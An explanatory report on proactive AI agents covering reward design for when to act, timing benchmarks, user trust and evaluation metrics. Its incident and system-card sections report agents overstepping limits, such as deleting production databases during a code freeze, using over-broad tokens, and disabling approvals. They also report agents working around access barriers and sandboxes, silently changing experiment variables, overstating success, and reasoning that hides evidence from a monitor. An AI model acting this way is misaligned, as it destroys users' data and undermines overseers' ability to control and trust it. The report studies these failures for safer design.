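In a replay of the logs, the system could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. It could also have hidden 53%, of which programmers had rejected 91%. Hiding suggestions at random would have been right 77.5% of the time, because programmers rejected that share of all suggestions in this test. The larger cut would also have removed about a fifth of the suggestions that they accepted. These figures imply that the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 38%. Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, but their formula undercounts the accepted suggestions that the system would have hidden. The replay can't show whether anyone would have worked faster.

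The logs also don't record what the programmer was doing when a suggestion appeared. In an earlier study by the same team, 21 programmers went back over their sessions and labelled their activity at each suggestion, such as thinking about their code or reading documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%. A programmer may ignore a good suggestion because they are busy with something else, and a model given only the code will wrongly learn that the suggestion was bad.

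Cursor, which makes a code editor, built the decision to stay silent into the model that writes the suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

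0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This is Horvitz's formula again, with B = 0.75 and C = 0.25. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would lower the threshold to 10%. Fu and colleagues do something similar in PRISM, where the values for false alarms and missed needs that guide the running agent also shape its training.

Cursor's method can improve a model only with data on that model's own suggestions, so old logs soon become useless. The company therefore releases a slightly updated model, watches how users respond, and updates it again, in rounds of 1.5 to 2 hours. It handles over 400 million requests a day, so it has plenty of data. The finished model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same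 (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so people would have ignored nearly all of the suggestions that were cut.

This is the strongest evidence so far that training can teach a model when not to make a suggestion, because it comes from real users doing their own work. But acceptance is an imperfect measure of usefulness. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source system, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A suggestion therefore counts as rejected even if the programmer uses its idea but types their own version, or is interrupted before responding.

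Training for acceptance also favours trivial suggestions, since people are more likely to accept one correct word than ten correct lines. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 164 programming problems by cutting off each correct solution at every possible length and using a model of acceptance to pick the version most likely to be accepted. When the programmer had already written some code, the chosen version ended within the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems, and it was just the first token in at least 40. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that optimising Copilot for acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts how many of the accepted characters programmers keep. An office agent rewarded for every accepted offer might likewise keep offering to rename files and never attempt the sales summary.

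Cursor's simplified reward for showing nothing is always zero, whether the programmer was typing easily or stuck. Training includes some randomness, so the model sometimes shows a suggestion it would normally have withheld, which reveals whether the user wanted it. This does little harm with grey text, but nobody would want an agent to email the sales team at random to test whether the email was wanted.

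### Labelling the right moments afterwards

*ProActor* trains an agent to follow a conversation between a client and a professional and propose software actions, such as opening the client's account. At each turn, the agent fills in whatever details it can and marks each action as ready or not. A language model creates the training labels by reading the entire conversation in hindsight and marking the turns at which each action would have been ready to take. If the client gives their name at turn three and the professional opens the account at turn six, the model might mark turns three through six, any of which would be a good time to act.

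Without the later turns, the labelling model missed 45.5% of the times employees opened an account, compared with 1.3% with them. But the windows don't open very early. The window was open by the turn when the employee acted in 87% of cases, but it had opened at least one turn earlier in only 43%. An agent trained on these labels mostly learns to act promptly, which is useful but falls short of anticipation.

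The researchers measure timing in two ways.

- **Proactive timing** is the share of proposed actions whose window hasn't closed. An action proposed at turn t counts if the labels mark it as ready at turn t or any later turn.
- **Fault trigger rate** is the share of the actions the agent marks as ready that never become appropriate.

If the window for the sales summary runs from 8:40 to 9:10, an offer at 8:50 counts as good timing and one at 9:20 doesn't. But an offer at 6:00 also counts, because the window hasn't opened yet. Nor is it a false trigger, since the user eventually wants the summary. These measures therefore can't penalise an agent for acting too early, which was the most common timing mistake in the group conversations described earlier.

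A third measure, action match, runs from 0 to 1 and shows how closely the proposed actions and their details agree with the labels.

Like LongNAP, the agent makes four attempts at each turn during training and learns from the better ones. Scoring each turn separately helps because one score for a conversation of 20 or more turns wouldn't show which action came at the wrong time.

The reward changes as training proceeds:

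reward = (1 − λ) × action match + λ × timing judgement

A language model judges the timing, with instructions to favour the earliest correct moment and mark down false triggers. The weight of this judgement, λ, rises from 0 to 0.3, so the agent first learns what to do and is then rewarded more and more for doing it early. The researchers also tried a three-phase reward that starts with a small timing bonus, then adds a penalty for false triggers, and finally drops the bonus. This version did worse on their combined index for customer-support conversations and about the same for mortgage consultations.

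The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini and one of the Qwen versions had no special training, and both reasoned step by step before answering.

| Method | Support: match | Support: timing | Support: false triggers | Mortgage: match | Mortgage: timing | Mortgage: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no special training | 0.43 | 17.8% | 2.5% | 0.35 | 7.6% | 0.01% |
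| Qwen, no special training | 0.42 | 18.4% | 3.1% | 0.22 | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| Qwen, action match only | 0.34 | 18.0% | 6.2% | 0.47 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen, timing judge only | 0.43 | 23.5% | 7.1% | 0.21 | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen, staged reward | 0.43 | 25.2% | 10.9% | 0.40 | 5.0% | 1.3% |

On the support conversations, the staged reward improved Qwen's timing without lowering its average action match, but false triggers more than tripled. The best action it proposed at each turn scored only 0.59, against 0.81 for Gemini. On the mortgage consultations, better timing came with a worse action match. Training with the timing judge alone produced the best timing and the worst match, rewarding only the match did the reverse, and the staged reward fell in between. Gemini had better timing than Qwen trained with the staged reward, almost no false triggers, and only a slightly lower match, so the case for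 special training is weak on this dataset.

When the researchers retrained all of Qwen's parameters to copy the labels in the support data, its match score rose to 0.48, but its timing score fell to 11.4% because it rarely marked anything as ready. GitHub describes a related limitation. Training a model to copy good edits can't explicitly teach it what makes an edit bad, so GitHub added reinforcement learning.

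All these scores depend on the labels. The researchers kept only the 70% of support conversations in which the labels agreed well with what employees had done. Before that step, 47% of the labelled windows were for actions that no employee took. Some of these were probably missed opportunities and others labelling errors, but the method includes no way to check with the client which were which.

### Helping with an unknown goal

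An agent can also learn from whether its help brings the user closer to their goal, without labels for good moments to act. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues train an assistant to play an assistance game, in which only the human knows the goal. The human builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The two share a reward of +1 for each block that either correctly places or removes, and −1 for each mistake.

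The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing. They think this is because an untrained assistant usually puts blocks in the wrong place, so it soon learns that building loses points and stops before it has learned to predict what the human wants. Extra incentives to build raised the share of the house it built to only 7%.

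AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to simulate possible moves. If there is a 70% chance that a block belongs somewhere, placing it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 30%, it is worth −0.4, so the assistant should wait or do something safer, such as digging the foundation, which requires little knowledge of the rest of the house.

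To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated human that behaved like a real one. Models trained only to maximise the reward finished the house far too quickly, while those trained only to imitate people, using 18 recorded sessions with five players, were too slow because small errors added up. Combining imitation with planning worked best. After ten minutes, the resulting simulated builder had completed 75% of the house on its own, compared with 80% for real people.

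| Assistant | Simulated human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts and copies the human's next move | 240 | 2% |
| Also imitates an expert human helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for an actual expert. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it could infer the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

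This is easier in Minecraft than in office work because the assistant can place blocks without interrupting anyone, mistakes are simple to undo, and the training software can check every block against the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots, with one language model playing a user who has a task and another judging whether the task gets done. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) also uses simulated users with unstated goals, and aims to maximise both the share of goals achieved and the share of the agent's plans that users accept.

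### What the rewards leave out

| Method | What it rewards | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Proposals that annotators would accept, and silence when they see no need | The actual user's opinion and the burden of repeated offers |
| Cursor | Suggestions that the user accepts | Needs that arise while the model shows nothing |
| ProActor | Early actions that match labels made in hindsight | The client's reaction and the harm from acting too early |
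| AssistanceZero | Progress towards the human's real goal | Interruptions and goals that software can't check |

Acceptance is the easiest of these to collect, but a system can't tell from a refusal what was wrong with the offer. In a study of 30 students and professionals by Oh and colleagues, only 26.7% were willing to accept correct help that competed with their current work. When the agent did the work overnight, 97.8% would accept it, even if they had to revise the result in the morning. If a system recorded only "rejected" in the first case, it might learn to stop offering that kind of help, when it should have learned to do the work at night. Participants also chose the agent that matched their preferred level of intervention 88.3% of the time when the quality of the work was equal.

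Tang and colleagues warn against maximising acceptance, trust or engagement. An agent might raise these scores by steering users towards whatever is easy for it to offer.

Rewarding an agent for acting more often is also risky. In *HALO* (2026), people judged whether models' choices to step in or stay silent were acceptable. Qwen3.8-27B stepped in 27 percentage points more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and its choices were acceptable 14 points more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro stepped in 29 points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its choices were acceptable 15 points less often. Pro gained six points from interventions that people accepted but lost 21 by stepping in when they would have accepted silence.

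The amount of data also limits which methods an office agent can use. Cursor can learn from hundreds of millions of requests a day, while one user's Monday summary produces at most 52 examples a year. An agent would have to learn the basics of timing from many users or simulations, then adjust to each person from very few examples. When the user requests the summary at 9:05, the agent can occasionally ask whether they would have liked it earlier, which makes those examples more informative.

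## What goes wrong when the prediction is wrong

If the user dismisses the Monday summary, the agent may have made any of four mistakes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Error | Example | Sign | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong need | The user wanted the expenses report, not the sales summary | They never use the work, even later | Wasted computing time and attention | Find better evidence of the need, or ask |
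| Wrong time | The summary appears during a phone call | They dismiss it, then open it an hour later | Lost concentration | Keep the work and show it at a break |
| Work taken too far | The agent emails a correct summary that the user meant to read first | They keep the content but undo the action or tighten the rules | Lost trust, and sometimes lost data or money | Stop at a draft unless the user has authorised more |
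| Overtaken by events | The manager cancels the meeting after the agent has finished | The work would have been right the day before | Depends on how far the agent has gone | Check again just before acting |

At 9:05, the first two errors look the same, because in both cases the user has closed a window. An agent that immediately lowers its estimate of how likely the request is may be correcting the wrong error. It should keep the draft and see whether the user comes back to it that morning.

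The third error makes the others worse. By the earlier estimates, an unwanted private draft wastes half a minute and an unwanted email to the team wastes 20 minutes, so acting fully on a wrong forecast wastes 40 times as much time as only preparing a draft.

An agent can also infer a need from something the user didn't mean as a request. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) describes running machine-learning experiments with Claude. After a passing remark or a question noted for later, the model would change several variables in the next run without saying so. Breunig then had to find the changes and repeat the run. Written instructions to hold the variables fixed and try one change at a time largely solved the problem, which also occurred with GPT and GLM models. Much of the harm came from the model not reporting its changes, since a list of them would have exposed the error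 before the run started.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model behind its dots, describes a test of whether dots notice when something changes halfway through a task, such as the user withdrawing a permission. The dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which a permission changed explicitly.

They did worse when they had to infer the change. In another test, a dot worked through a series of related tasks, and what it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so. It overstepped in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe, and a typical one was carrying information from one task into another or editing a shared document. The tests differ in other ways too, but they suggest that a user who cancels the sales meeting should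 tell the agent directly.

### Agents that deleted what nobody asked them to delete

The best-documented recent failures involve lost data. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

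PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, had a similar experience in April 2026 while using Claude Opus 4.6 through the code editor Cursor. According to Techzine, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it on its own. It used an access token that was meant for one limited function but gave broad powers over the company's cloud hosting. The agent deleted the company's production database and backups, as the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a public record of AI incidents, describes in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The service was down for 30 hours. The hosting company, Railway, later told Live Science that it had restored the data, and that it keeps disaster backups as well as the user's own.

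In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted people's files in what the company called "a handful" of cases. The Decoder reports that this happened when users had given the model full access to their computer. The model tried to point the variable that stores the home folder's location to a temporary folder, but wiped the home folder instead. OpenAI called this an "honest mistake" and said it would add safeguards and steer people towards safer settings. The OECD is harsher in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), blaming the way the model interpreted instructions and permissions. Both could be true, since writing a faulty command and running it without asking are separate problems.

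In each of these cases, people had assigned the work and the agent added a destructive step of its own, so none of them involved a wrongly predicted request. They still matter for proactive agents, which often have the same tools but no instruction to check a step against. If the token PocketOS's agent used had really been limited to one function, the agent could not have deleted the database, whatever it had inferred about the task.

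An agent's own explanation is poor evidence of what happened, and the record of its commands and permissions is much better. Replit's agent admitted running unauthorised commands, and the one at PocketOS wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." But Breunig points out that a model will almost always apologise to an annoyed user, even for a good decision. Asking the agent for an explanation is still worthwhile, because it may mention a forgotten instruction that the user can then look up.

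### How often models exceed their instructions

Incidents show what can happen, but estimating how often requires other evidence, such as system cards, which give rates mostly from tests designed to provoke mistakes. OpenAI had already reported in its card for GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things the user hadn't asked for, though it still did so rarely. Anthropic had also noted more "overly agentic behavior" during computer use in Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using.

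OpenAI's later card compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written policy on when to stop and get approval.

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
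|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data disclosed | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy prevented more than half of Sol's errors, but it made little difference to Astra overall and didn't reduce Astra's disclosures of private data. A rule about asking first helps most when the model can recognize that an action is important. Sending a payment is obviously important, but the model can easily miss the importance of including one confidential figure in an otherwise routine email.

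OpenAI also tested what models do when they hit a barrier such as an "access denied" message, a situation close to the one at PocketOS. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes in these tests were mostly low, but 19% is a high rate for an agent that works while its user is asleep.

To estimate rates in ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using a simulator in place of the real tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (about one in 1,600) and 73 of Sol's as something that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. If a company's work resembled OpenAI's and its staff gave Astra 10,000 tasks a day, it could expect about six such flags a day. The monitor also flagged less serious problems, such as overstating success, on 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's.

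One of the serious cases involved the kind of standing arrangement that a proactive agent relies on. A user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the result under certain conditions. Astra enabled every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled the helper. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Under the permission record described earlier, an agent may take only actions that are clearly allowed.

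The improvement from Sol to Astra may be smaller than the flags suggest. The monitor judged the models partly by their written reasoning, and OpenAI says in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, in 9.6% of the replayed tasks against 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

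Anthropic's models show the same trend. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic also found signs inside the model that it represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. In a later test with a deliberately weakened sandbox (the barrier that confines a model to its workspace), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most of those scenarios could only be solved by escaping, so neither figure is an estimate of everyday behaviour.

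Only a few tests cover unprompted work directly. In one, OpenAI gave dots misleading hints through the notifications that guide their proactive work, and found no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks. That is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%.

### What one overstep does to trust

A wrong prediction can do harm even when the agent does the work correctly. Oh and colleagues examined this in a study they published with Proactivity-Gym, their simulated test for proactive agents. The 30 participants were 24 students and six professionals, and nearly all had used AI agents. They read 14 scenarios in 40 to 60 minutes and answered as if they were the user.

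Three scenarios were about timing. In one, a user is finishing a job application that needs eight credits of AI usage. The agent offers to write up the user's work history for the next application, but doing so would leave only four credits. These scenarios produced the acceptance rates mentioned earlier, 26.7% for correct help that competed with current work and 97.8% for overnight help that needed correcting.

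These two figures measure different things. For the second, participants chose between correcting the agent's work and producing the material themselves, and on average they were willing to spend 20 minutes on corrections. In comparable cases, Oh and colleagues found that moving the help to the night raised acceptance by 67.7 percentage points, to about 94%. Much of that increase came from the agent no longer getting in the way of an urgent job. When immediate help took ten minutes to review and threatened neither deadlines nor resources, 64.4% still preferred to have it done overnight. One participant who didn't prefer overnight help pointed out that they couldn't correct the agent halfway through if they were asleep.

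Four other scenarios followed an agent through a simulated week. In one, the user tells the agent to always ask before adding a language-review session to the calendar. The agent asks on day two, but on day four it adds a session without asking and then tells the user. The session is the right one and clashes with nothing. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days two, four and seven.

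Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent that had respected the user's wishes about how far to go then ignored them, and rose by 1.27 when it respected them again. Among participants who saw an agent get this right, then wrong, then right again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though they rated the last action 4.71 for appropriateness. Each further correct step by an agent that had made no such mistake added only 0.17 points, which suggests that rebuilding trust would take a while.

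Participants minded unauthorised action more than needless questions. When the user had asked to approve everything, participants made 68.3% of their choices in favour of an agent that asked first but left something out, over one that did complete work without asking. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, they made only 15.0% of their choices in favour of an agent that did so but left something out, over one that asked anyway but did complete work. Needless questions still damaged trust. One participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice."

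The results support starting with drafts and widening the agent's authority later, but the exact numbers deserve little weight. The agent's actions did not affect participants' own calendars, and the simulated week between ratings lasted only a few minutes. The survey also showed participants their previous rating next to the agent's new behaviour, which may have encouraged them to mark a change. The agent in the example broke a rule that the user had stated twice. Misjudging an unstated preference might reduce trust less, while emailing wrong figures to a client would probably reduce it more.

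### When a wrong forecast looks right

Unlike the errors described so far, some wrong forecasts leave no sign that the user can see, because the agent's action changes what the user asks for.

In an invented example, the user would choose a summary by product on 60% of Mondays and by region on 40%. The agent predicts one layout and shows it to them. They accept it if it's the one they want, but if it isn't, they settle for it half the time and ask for the other layout the rest of the time.

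| Layout the agent predicts | User takes it | User asks for the other |
|---|---|---|
| By region | 70% | 30% |
| By product | 80% | 20% |

If three of the first four requests happen to be for regions, the agent may start by predicting "region". Its records will then show that it was right 70% of the time, so it will keep predicting "region". The agent can't tell from those records that the user would have preferred the product version on most Mondays, or that on 30% of Mondays they are working from a layout they wouldn't have chosen.

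Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general form in 2020 and called it *performative prediction*. Let θ be a prediction rule and D(θ) the data that appear once the rule is in use. Its *performative risk* is

PR(θ) = the average error of θ on data from D(θ)

Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed, so D doesn't depend on θ. When D does depend on θ, a developer might aim for a rule that is *stable* or one that is *optimal*. A rule is stable if retraining on the data it has produced gives the same rule, and optimal if no other rule has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining leads to a stable rule if the predictions affect the data weakly enough. But a stable rule needn't be optimal. In the example, both rules are stable, but only "product" is optimal. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes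 the same loop, in which a model influences its surroundings and then learns from the results.

Even the optimal rule is optimal only in how accurately it predicts. Suppose the user never asks for a bare list of totals but accepts one on 90% of Mondays because it takes seconds to read. Predicting the list is then more accurate than predicting either layout, even though the list is never the user's first choice.

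Checking the agent's probabilities might not reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that it is always possible to find forecasts that influence the outcome and are still perfectly calibrated, but that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in what happens. For example, a user might need the summary only when a director attends the meeting, every other week, but accept the draft on 80% of Mondays whether or not the director is coming. A forecast of 80% every week is then calibrated but, as with the earlier agent that had no calendar, doesn't distinguish the weeks when the user needs the summary from the weeks when they don't.

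Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the idea's history, gives the example of a predicted traffic jam that may never form because drivers avoid the road. Delivering a summary before the user asks likewise prevents the request, which is the censoring problem described earlier.

### Learning to change what the user wants

In the layout example, the user put up with the second-best version without their tastes changing, but over months their tastes may change too. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system that chooses what people see online, if trained to do well over a long period, has an incentive to move them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

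An office agent rewarded for accepted offers could have the same incentive. Suppose users accept a full sales analysis 60% of the time every month. They accept a simple table only 50% of the time for the first three months, but 90% after that, because they have stopped expecting anything more. An agent trained on one month's results would offer the analysis, but one trained on a whole year's results would offer the table, because the table's acceptance rate averages 80% over the year. The agent could learn to do this without planning to lower people's expectations, since training would favour whatever raised the total number of accepted offers.

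One remedy is to train the agent on short-term results only. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that systems trained this way may still learn to influence people. They can also influence people by accident. If the agent offers simple tables to save computing time, for example, the user may get used to them, and the next round of training will treat this new taste as one the user always had.

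Carroll and colleagues propose that developers estimate how a system would change its users before releasing it. They train a model of users on past behaviour, simulate the new system's influence, and penalise changes that go beyond a range they consider safe. Allowing some change makes sense because not every change is bad. A user might discover through the agent that regional figures are more useful, for example. One candidate for the safe range is how people's preferences would have developed without the system, but this is hard to estimate for an assistant that someone uses every day, as there may be no recent record of what they do without it.

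This research concerns recommender systems, and much of it is theory or simulation. It shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show that office agents have changed what people ask for. People also have more ways to object to an assistant than to a video feed, because they can tell the assistant what they want.

### How far users' corrections help

People reject unwanted help, as they did with Microsoft's paperclip and with most of the suggestions in the earlier studies of writers and programmers. Participants in the trust study rated an agent lower after it made a single harmless calendar entry without permission. An agent that kept interrupting people or acting without permission would therefore probably not look successful for long.

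Users correct errors much less reliably when the errors are small or hidden. A user can reject a suggestion they see, but Breunig had to search for the variables that Claude had changed. The summary by region is even harder to catch because it isn't wrong. The user may never mention it because it's easier to put up with it than to spend a minute correcting it.

An agent's acceptance rate can rise when users turn it off. Suppose 60 of 100 users accept 70% of its offers and the other 40 accept 20%, for an average of 50%. If those 40 turn it off, the rate rises to 70%, though the agent hasn't improved. Developers should track how many users turn the agent off as well as how many offers the remaining users accept.

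The agent should also label unprompted requests and accepted drafts differently in its data. A request that the user types unprompted is good evidence of what they want, while acceptance of a ready-made draft is weaker evidence. For the same reason, an open question such as "What do you need for the meeting?" reveals more than "Shall I send the regional summary?"

A more direct test is to withhold the offer on, say, one Monday in five. The agent still prepares its draft, so a user who asks gets it at once and loses only the time it takes to type the request. The agent should tell the user beforehand that they will have to ask that week, because otherwise they may wait for the summary to arrive as usual. It should also skip the test before an important meeting. The test gives about ten observations a year, too few to show whether the user mildly prefers products or regions. But if the user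 asks for nothing on ten such Mondays, the agent can be 95% confident that they would ask less than about 26% of the time, even if they accept the draft whenever it is offered.

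## Testing an agent that acts before it is asked

Withholding the sales summary on some Mondays shows whether the user would have asked for it. A full test also has to cover times when the user wants nothing and show that the user is better off than with an agent that waits for instructions.

### Choosing the moments to score

The tester starts by listing *decision points*, the moments when the agent could step in. For an office agent, these might be each new email, each time the user switches applications, and every ten minutes in between. At most of these points the agent should do nothing, and the test should include such points in the same proportion as in real use.

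In a made-up example, a tester and a user review 200 decision points from one working week, and the user wanted help at 20 of them.

| | User wanted help | User wanted nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stepped in | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Agent stayed silent | 5 | 165 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

- **Precision** is the share of the agent's interventions that the user wanted. Here it is 15 out of 30, or 50%.
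- **Recall** is the share of the user's needs that the agent acted on, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%.
- **False-trigger rate** is the share of the moments without a need at which the agent stepped in anyway, which is 15 out of 180, or about 8%.

Researchers don't all calculate the last of these in the same way. ProActor's rate, for example, is a share of the actions that the agent marks as ready. The same 15 mistakes are 8% of the moments without a need and 50% of the interventions, so anyone comparing two agents has to check how each rate was calculated. As in the earlier base-rate example, overall accuracy doesn't distinguish this agent from one that never acts, because both would be right at 180 of the 200 moments.

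Leaving out moments when the agent should stay silent raises the base rate of needs, which makes the agent look better. If the tester kept all 20 needs but only 20 of the other 180 moments, this agent's precision would rise from 50% to about 90%.

### Timing, depth, burden and calibration

An agent can meet a real need at the wrong time. When scoring timing, many tests allow a fixed margin around one correct moment. *FLUID* (2026), which concerns guidance for people doing practical tasks, instead uses a window that opens when the user stops speaking or first shows a need, and closes when help is no longer useful. The score varies within the window and is zero outside it. *FLUID*'s average covers only needed interventions, so a tester still has to count the unneeded ones separately. The PITCH benchmark from Wang and colleagues takes its windows from the people who were in the conversation.

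To measure depth, the tester compares how far the agent went with how far the user wanted it to go, and records whether the agent did too much or too little. A single percentage for "wrong depth" would count a missed opportunity, such as only drafting an email the agent had permission to send, the same as an error that may do lasting harm, such as sending an email it should only have drafted.

Burden is the time the agent takes from its user, including time spent reading offers, dismissing them, checking drafts and undoing mistakes. It helps to measure burden per day as well as per offer. The 15 unwanted interventions in the table come to three every working day, which many people would find annoying even if each took only a few seconds to dismiss.

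The tester also needs to check whether the agent's probabilities match how often users want the action. Suppose when the agent predicts a 95% chance that the user wants the summary emailed, the user wants it only 85% of the time. With the values from the Monday example, the agent sends the email, although at 85% sending is worth 5.5 minutes and asking first is worth 6.5. If the agent predicted 80% and the true figure were 60%, the error wouldn't matter, because asking is the best choice at both. Calibration therefore matters most near the action thresholds. The tester should check it separately for working weeks and holidays, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

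### When a better score means worse help

Suppose each wanted intervention in the table saves two minutes and each unwanted one wastes three. The agent saves 30 minutes over the week and wastes 45, so the user would have been 15 minutes better off with an agent that waited to be asked. A more cautious agent that intervenes ten times, eight of them wanted, saves 16 minutes and wastes six. Yet the first agent has the higher F1 score, 0.60 against 0.53.

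Recorded data also can't show how a person would react to the agent. A real user may start ignoring its offers, spend longer checking its work, or switch it off. Tang and colleagues argue that none of F1, the quality of the help, or the acceptance rate is enough on its own to show an agent's value in use. They propose judging evidence separately on how realistic the interaction is, how good the comparison is, and how long researchers track outcomes for the people involved.

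The test should compare the agent with one that has the same model and tools but waits for instructions. Otherwise, evaluators could attribute a benefit to the agent's initiative when it came from a better model.

### Simulated weeks in Proactivity-Gym

Proactivity-Gym, the simulated test from Oh and colleagues, includes a user who reacts. It has ten scenarios in areas such as travel, research and shopping, each covering seven to ten simulated days. Together they contain 124 tasks, some of which arise only if the agent did something earlier.

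In the shopping scenario, a user called Jordan asks on Monday evening whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent answers, notices that Jordan also needs a £10 cable, and schedules a stock check for the next morning. On Tuesday, Jordan has a 20-minute phone session, but the purchase takes ten minutes and a warranty takes another 20. Orders close at noon and the warranty can wait up to 30 days, so the agent should deal with the purchase and put off the warranty. On Sunday, the monitor's price falls by £15. If Jordan bought it, the agent should prepare a refund claim, and if not, it should offer the new price.

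Each scenario has three versions of the user. In this one, the "Reviewer" wants to be asked before every action, including saving a purchase plan. The "Planner" lets the agent save the plan without asking but not buy anything, and the "Operator" also lets it make the £160 purchase. All three want to be asked before the agent makes a refund claim. Fixed rules determine what the simulated user approves, and a language model only words the reply, so the model can't grant extra permission by accident.

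Oh and colleagues score four things.

- **Task capability**, from 0 to 100, covers finding the need and doing the work well. It combines fixed checks with the verdicts of two language models acting as judges.
- **Scheduling** covers one clash per scenario, like the one between the purchase and the warranty. A run counts as correct only if the agent attends to the urgent task and explicitly puts off the other.
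- **Depth match** is the share of tasks in which the agent went exactly as far as the user wanted.
- **Judged trust**, from 1 to 5, is the two judges' rating of how trustworthy the agent would seem to the user.

The test covered nine models, each in up to three *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. The harnesses were Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. There were 23 combinations of model and harness, with 90 runs each. The table shows each model's average across its harnesses.

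| Model | Task capability | Scheduling | Depth match | Judged trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% | 4.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7% | 50.5% | 3.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8% | 51.4% | 3.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.6 | 10.8% | 46.8% | 3.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.5 | 3.7% | 46.1% | 3.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 43.9 | 6.3% | 47.0% | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 39.8 | 2.4% | 45.3% | 3.10 |
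| Gemma 4 12B | 22.4 | 0.9% | 38.9% | 2.87 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 0.2% | 42.1% | 1.85 |

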